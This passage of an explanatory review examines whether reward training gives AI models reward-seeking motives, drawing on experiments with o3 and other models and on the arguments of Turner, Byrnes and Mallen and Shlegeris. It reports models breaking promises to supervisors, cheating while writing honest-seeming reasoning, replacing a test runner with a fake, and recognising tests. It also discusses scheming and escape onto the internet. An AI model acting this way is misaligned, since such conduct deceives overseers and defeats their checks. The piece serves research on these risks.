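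Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for pursuit by changing what a model believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, in a task they couldn't finish without it.

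| Training version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

As in outcome devaluation, a simple habit should persist regardless of the new information. The late version changed its behavior drastically, so habit is a poor explanation for its broken promises. But it already broke its promise at a similar rate before reading any documents, so most of the difference came from the copy that became more honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded.

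The documents might have made the model obey any authority they described, so Højmark and colleagues checked this with a similar experiment on harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, developers or a fictional European law as its reward training progressed. Its preferences among the other authorities changed much less. The researchers also trained three other models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified which authority each of them favored.

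This is the strongest evidence that reward training can make a model seek reward, but it comes mainly from one series of models that had not yet had any safety training, so we can't assume that the released o3 would behave the same way.

Yudelson and Ivanov found a more limited tendency. Their models sought reward more than before training, mostly in programming tasks or where it was obvious how to score. In less familiar tasks, they often tried one trick and gave up. In one maze task, a model could search the files for the program that calculated its reward and exploit it. The model seldom searched, but it exploited the program the few times it found it. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that their models had learned a set of tricks and a slight drive to use them, not a general drive for reward.

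Højmark and colleagues also tested a hacking version of GPT-OSS 120b trained by Redwood Research, a safety organization. It shifted toward the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A hacking version of Kimi K2.5 shifted much less. These results don't necessarily conflict with Yudelson and Ivanov's, because coding style is close to what such models practice for reward. A model might seek reward in programming and have different motives elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as dependent on the situation.

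### Reading motives from words and actions

All these studies infer motives from what models do and write, and the same evidence often fits more than one motive. A model that pleases a grader could value the reward itself, or it could want something else that depends on the reward, such as being deployed, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues. In a discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one critic saw no goal in some of Claude Opus's behavior and thought the model was obeying an "overpowering urge". This disagreement is much the same as the one over whether a rat presses a lever to get food or out of habit.

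A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what motivates it. Golechha and colleagues found models that wrote as though they were solving a problem honestly and then cheated. This happened more often when training penalized a model more heavily for departing from its original behavior. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that wrote so much about what its testers might want it to think that its reasoning could support almost any interpretation. Telling a model what a grader prefers is also an unreliable test, because the model may recognize that it is being tested. In one of Højmark's examples, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and chose the coding style that users wanted.

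OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, a study of models that hide their aims, acknowledges that its results depend on being able to read and trust what models write. OpenAI considers the field unprepared for models that can recognize when they are being trained or tested but whose reasoning nobody can read. It urges developers to keep reasoning readable until researchers have better methods.

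Experiments that use documents to change a model's beliefs depend less on what the model writes, but they work only if the model comes to believe the documents. Jose and Stastny's model defended its documents' view of hacking but still generalized as if hacking were wrong. If two copies of a model differ little under Højmark's method, the model may not be seeking reward, or it may not have believed what it read about the grader.

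## Arguments about how reward shapes an AI's motives

Researchers often can't tell from experiments which motive led to a rewarded act, so they also try to infer which motives the training process should produce. Some treat a trained system much as Skinner treated a pigeon, as the product of its history of reinforcement. Others expect that as systems become more capable, their knowledge will matter more than this history.

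### Is reinforcement learning behaviorism?

In an interview for Crair's *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs* (2025), Richard Sutton called reinforcement learning "basically instrumental learning", another name for operant conditioning. But he and three co-authors had earlier distinguished reinforcement learning from behaviorism in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They proposed that maximizing reward in a rich environment could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. For example, an agent that earned a point for each round pebble it collected might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and even set up a company. They noted that behaviorists had already explained language by reward, but wrote that reinforcement learning differs in "allowing an agent to construct and use internal state", such as a memory or a model of its surroundings.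 They also accepted that some knowledge must be innate, because a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replied that reinforcement learning is a modern form of radical behaviorism. In his view, its states and actions are stimuli and responses under new names. Skinner, he said, never denied that organisms have internal states, but treated them as secondary to the organism's genes and history. Glukhov also thought that reward alone is a poor guide. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness could get rid of the utensils, pets and children that make the mess, so someone must tell it beforehand what not to do.

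*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning inherited behaviorism's neglect of internal structure, and compares a policy that has stopped changing to a habit. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) makes a milder criticism from within the field. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, which specifies how actions lead to new situations and rewards, but no standard model of an agent. The paper calls this emphasis on environments "behaviourist" and argues for balancing it rather than abandoning it.

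Glukhov is right that Skinner allowed internal states, so Silver's answer doesn't separate the two fields as neatly as it seems to. But Skinner denied that such states explain behavior, whereas reinforcement learning researchers routinely use them as explanations. For example, when PlaNet and DreamerV2 kept heading for a goal that had lost its value, Wan and colleagues traced the mistake to old records in the systems' memories. The comparison with habit suits a simple learner such as Sarsa but not the Sokoban network that learned to plan, so a behaviorist training rule can evidently produce a system that a behaviorist account describes badly.

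### Associationist training without an associationist mind

In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) develops this point into a partial defense of associationism, the broader tradition to which Thorndike and Skinner belonged. Associationists hold that the brain learns by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. Rothschild argues that most modern AI relies on one method of this general kind, in which an algorithm makes many small changes to a network to reduce its errors.

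The difficult part of training a network was finding errors to correct. A language model predicts a missing word, and the text supplies the answer. To train an image generator, researchers add noise to pictures and have the network predict the noise. A chess program's only feedback is whether it won or lost, so temporal-difference learning builds a target for each position from the program's own later predictions.

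Rothschild thinks this success supports two associationist ideas, that learning is gradual error correction and that the same rule works in very different domains. The success also undermines the old objection that association is too weak to explain complicated thought. Crair reports a related puzzle that the biologist Johan Lind calls the associative learning paradox. Biologists tend to dismiss association as too simple to explain complex animal behavior, while computer scientists celebrate it for producing humanlike behavior in machines.

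Rothschild sets three limits on this defense. The training is associationist, but the trained system isn't, because it can work through a new problem step by step while its weights stay fixed. The success of AI also depends on network designs that no associationist foresaw, such as vision networks that process every small patch of an image in the same way. Finally, a general learning rule is compatible with strong innate biases about numbers, space or other minds, so AI doesn't show that people start as blank slates. All of this assumes that AI systems are useful models of human learning, a question Rothschild leaves to further evidence.

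Error correction describes how a critic learns to predict reward, but it fits REINFORCE less well, because REINFORCE is never given the correct action and has to find it by trying. Sutton has said that supervised learning doesn't happen in nature. Rothschild answers that brains may construct their own targets, and cites the match between dopamine and prediction errors. Burke's experiments have made that match less certain. Mice learned much more from each reward when rewards were rare, which standard error-correcting rules don't predict.

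### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argued that a system that learned from reward need not pursue reward if training produces something unlike the training rule. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting reward. Many researchers expected advanced systems to become reward optimizers, but Turner thought most such systems would not.

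Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts and decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts might include "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". If the person was not thinking about reward, there is no thought about reward to strengthen. But a person who went out thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" could gradually come to care about reward itself.

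Turner applied the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The robot may eventually work out that the button changes its policy. But its training has strengthened computations about trash, so it has no obvious reason to want to press the button. If it did press the button, it would learn to keep pressing and would stop collecting trash. A robot that cared about trash and understood this would leave the button alone. Turner thinks people avoid some addictive drugs for the same reason.

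One objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner answered that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue reproductive success as such. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always comes with it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object there, training favors going to red objects as strongly as it favors seeking reward.

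Some algorithms come with proofs that they will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner pointed out that these proofs assume conditions that don't hold in the real world, such as trying every action. A robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. A person can choose not to try cocaine, even though it would be very rewarding.

### Two corrections

Turner later narrowed the argument twice. In November 2022 he withdrew the claim that policy gradient methods, which include REINFORCE, reinforce the computations that came before a reward. He wrote that the claim is not true in general, and that reward instead makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

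A small example shows why the original claim fails. Suppose a simulated cat sees a loop and a lamp, and its tendency to pull the loop is the sum of one weight for each. The loop's weight is large and the lamp's is zero, so the lamp doesn't affect the cat's choice. After a rewarded pull, REINFORCE still adds the same amount to both weights, because raising either makes pulling more likely. The lamp now makes the cat more likely to pull, although it played no part in causing the rewarded pull.

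If a network contains a signal that predicts reward, training could give that signal influence over the network's actions even if it had none before. So the absence of reward-seeking thoughts early in training is weaker protection against later reward-seeking than the pizza example suggests. The essay mentions a similar possibility, but treats it as only one of many directions a system's values might take.

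In September 2023 Turner added that the essay addresses only model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used successor PPO. The essay still includes Turner's opinion that its main lessons apply more broadly.

### Could capable planners pursue reward?

Critics replied that systems with a model of their environment often do pursue reward. A program that searches possible moves and picks the one with the highest predicted reward does so explicitly. People also plan ahead, at least for important decisions, and a good planner might discover what its successes have in common.

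Restricting the argument to model-free training doesn't fully answer this, because such training can produce a network that itself learns from reward. Suppose there are two levers and only the left one gives a reward. A network with no memory learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it even if the reward moves to the right lever after training. Now suppose the network can also see its recent rewards, and the reward moves between the levers from time to time during training. If the reward moves again after training, this network may pull the wrong lever a few times and then change to the other, even though its weights no longer change.

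Unlike the first network, the second has learned to follow reward. But it might use rewards only as evidence about which lever works, in which case it wouldn't be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. To find out, an experimenter would have to offer it reward without the lever's usual result.

Varied training could also favor reward-seeking. If training covers a hundred kinds of task equally often, a tendency to work out what earns reward can help in all of them, while a fondness for mazes helps only in mazes. Turner raised this possibility himself, but noted that varied training also favors a collection of task-specific values that lead to the same decisions as reward-seeking.

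The game and maze experiments mostly support Turner's argument, since agents that earned reward for coins or cheese learned to pursue walls and corners. But those agents had little chance to learn what a reward was. Language models are trained on text about graders, scores and cheating before their reward training begins, and Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analyzed that case.

The results from o3 are therefore a harder test. The version from late in training usually broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and usually kept it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model with only strengthened habits should not have responded so strongly to information about the grader. But Højmark's team did not show that the model valued reward for its own sake, and Yudelson and Ivanov's models mostly learned separate tricks. Turner's claim that reward does not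 automatically become the goal has held up well, but his expectation that reward would be at most a secondary motive looks doubtful for at least one series of models.

### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope published shard theory in September 2022 as an account of human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes values as influences on decisions that are formed by reinforcement and active in particular contexts. For example, a friend's smile triggers reward in a person's brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. These thoughts become a "friendship shard", which affects later decisions involving friends.

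Pope and Turner use the example of a baby who likes juice to explain how a simple shard grows. At first, reward strengthens only the baby's tendency to reach for a juice pouch it can see. Later, reward strengthens the tendency to turn toward places where the pouch might be, and then to think about where someone left it. The juice shard now favors any plan the baby expects to lead to juice. When several shards are active, they compete, as if each were bidding for the plans it favors.

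On this theory, people inherit few of their values directly. The genome can specify a reward for sugar because taste signals arrive through predictable nerves. But it can't easily specify a fear of death, because each brain has to learn the concept of death, and the genome can't locate in advance the neurons that will represent it. Pope and Turner therefore suppose that genes supply a learning process and some simple sources of reward, and that people learn most of their values through experience.

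Critics point out that genes account for some of the differences between people in many attitudes, including political ones. Turner replies that mathematical ability is heritable too, though the genome probably contains no mathematics. Genes could affect how quickly parts of the brain learn, or how they are wired at birth. This is a reasonable answer, because heritability measures differences between people and doesn't show how genes produce them. But the answer also implies that two people with the same rewards could come to value different things, so a history of reward can't fully explain a person's values.

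The evidence for shard theory from neuroscience is mixed. In lampreys, a primitive kind of fish, different brain regions send competing signals for actions such as fleeing or mating, and the striatum selects the strongest, which resembles the bidding between shards. But each region seems to specialize in a behavior that all lampreys need, so this is better evidence that shards compete than that experience creates them. Critics also note that people can deliberately direct their attention and adopt explicit goals, which shard theory doesn't easily explain because it attributes behavior to many local influences. Others think that most human values come through language and culture, with reward providing only a foundation.

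Several of the experiments on animals and people are hard to explain with a simple version of shard theory. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever as soon as their bodies needed salt, although every earlier experience with it had been unpleasant, so reinforcement had not built that attraction. McDougle's volunteers treated a new image as a goal within seconds of being told it was one. A shard theorist can say that older shards, such as a wish to do well, gave the image its value, but the volunteers still had to understand the instruction. The maze network that chose between cheese and the corner according to the layout fits the theory better, though it is only one small network.

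Shard theory keeps much of behaviorism. *Shard Theory*, an overview written for a research training program, defines its subject as the relationship between an agent's "reinforcement schedules" and its learned values, using Ferster and Skinner's vocabulary. Like Skinner, who also allowed for inherited reinforcers, the theory's proponents explain adult motives by what someone was doing when reward came, and they expect a motive to depend on the situation. But they drop Skinner's rule that wants and beliefs explain nothing. In shard theory, reward strengthens computations inside the learner, including ones that use a model of the world to plan, and the resulting wants cause later behavior. The theory thus applies response strengthening to thoughts as well as acts.

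### Rewards that see only behavior

In *"Behaviorist" RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on what an observer could see from outside, such as the system's actions and their results. Nearly all rewards that AI researchers use are behaviorist in this sense, including scores from human raters. One exception is a curiosity reward, which depends on what the system finds surprising. Byrnes thinks that human social and moral drives are exceptions too, because the brain's reward system responds partly to what a person is thinking.

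He argues that a penalty for lying is also a penalty for getting caught lying, and nothing in the reward separates the two. Suppose an AI has 100 opportunities to lie. A lie the graders miss earns 1 point more than honesty, a lie they catch earns 1 point less, and they would catch 90 of the 100. An AI that always lies scores 80 points less than an honest one. An AI that lies only when the graders would miss it scores 10 points more, so training favors it over the honest one.

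Catching the AI more often may not help. Byrnes compares the AI to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished for several escape attempts. The prisoner has learned which attempts fail, but will still leave if a riot opens the gates. Byrnes also does not think the AI will learn a simple rule such as "don't lie" instead of a rule with exceptions just because the simple rule is easier to learn. For example, the game-playing program MuZero can learn that touching ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

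Byrnes fears that a capable system would learn to scheme, which he defines as pretending to cooperate while looking for opportunities to do something very harmful. It could learn this because a copy of itself that had escaped onto the internet could help with almost any goal, from winning games to writing papers. He is mainly concerned with future AI that learns the way he thinks the brain does, by planning and reward. He grants that today's language models owe most of their abilities to pretraining, and that training on human ratings has not given them a desire to escape. But he notes that models trained on checkable tasks already lie and cheat, and he expects the good influence of pretraining to weaken as reward training grows.

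The experiments support part of this. When researchers made the tests hard to tamper with, GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran them with a fake, and some of Golechha's models wrote as if they were being honest and then cheated. But inoculation prompting changed what models learned from the same rewarded cheating, so a reward based only on behavior doesn't by itself determine the motive.

The maze results also suggest that graders may not have to catch every lie. Agents often failed to learn about exceptions that came up in only a few percent of mazes, because ignoring them lost them so little reward. If graders missed one lie in a thousand, always being honest would score almost as well as lying only when the lie would be missed, and the system might never learn to lie selectively. This argument is weaker for a system that can work out for itself when nobody is checking.

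Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, suggested in 2022 that the reward function should get smarter along with the system it trains. Byrnes guesses that this means using AI assistants to catch misbehavior. He accepts that these assistants could limit how far a system drifts toward scheming, but thinks a few undetected violations would still teach it to avoid getting caught.

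### Several motives for the same behavior

Turner and Byrnes both start from reward but predict very different motives. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris tried to bring predictions like these together in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat a motive as a pattern inside the AI that favors actions expected to lead to a certain result. Training gives a motive more influence if the actions it favors earn reward. To predict which motives will do well, a researcher draws a diagram of the causes and effects of reward and finds the result each motive is directed at. The researcher then asks whether pursuing that result would help the motive survive training.

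Three kinds of motive can do equally well in their simplest version:

| Kind of motive | Why it does well in training | Likely behavior after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker, such as a reward-seeker | It aims at reward, or at its own continued influence | Probably does whatever is still being rewarded |
| Schemer | It needs influence later to achieve a long-term goal | Tries to gain power |
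| Kludge | Several narrower motives together earn high reward | Depends on the mixture |

An AI with the motive that developers intended may earn less reward than an AI with any of these three. If some of the tests for a coding task are wrong, an AI that only wants to write correct programs will earn less reward than one that also satisfies the faulty tests. Developers can narrow this gap by correcting the tests, or by changing their instructions so that the rewarded behavior no longer counts as disobedience.

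Training can't choose between motives that produce exactly the same rewarded behavior, so other influences have to decide. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian reasoning. In a simplified form:

odds after training = odds before training × relative success in training

If a kludge is initially three times as likely as a schemer and both earn the same reward, the kludge is still three times as likely afterwards. Pretraining and the ease with which a network can represent each motive both affect these starting odds. A single general motive may also have an advantage in new tasks, where none of a collection of narrow motives applies. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few narrow motives may be enough.

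Developers also test models before release and might, for instance, credibly promise an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and so reveal its motive, while an AI that cared about keeping its influence would refuse.

Mallen and Shlegeris's model fits the existing results well, but it would have fitted many other results too. Yudelson and Ivanov's AI models look like kludges, the late version of o3 looks more like a reward-seeker, and in the coin game the wall and the coin earned the same reward until the researchers separated them. Thorndike's satisfiers had a similar weakness, because nobody could identify them independently of their effects. Mallen and Shlegeris partly avoid this problem, since a researcher can use their diagram to work out how much reward a motive would earn before training starts. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the starting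 odds of each motive, which matter most when several motives earn equal reward.

Mallen later clarified that the model is mainly meant to show that motives which look identical in training can lead to very different behavior afterwards. It doesn't cover what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives, though he thinks such reflection might be the most important influence of all. He also points out that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from what evolution selected. He expects AI systems' motives to keep changing during use in a similar way, especially once the systems have better memories, communicate more effectively with one another and gain some control over their own learning.
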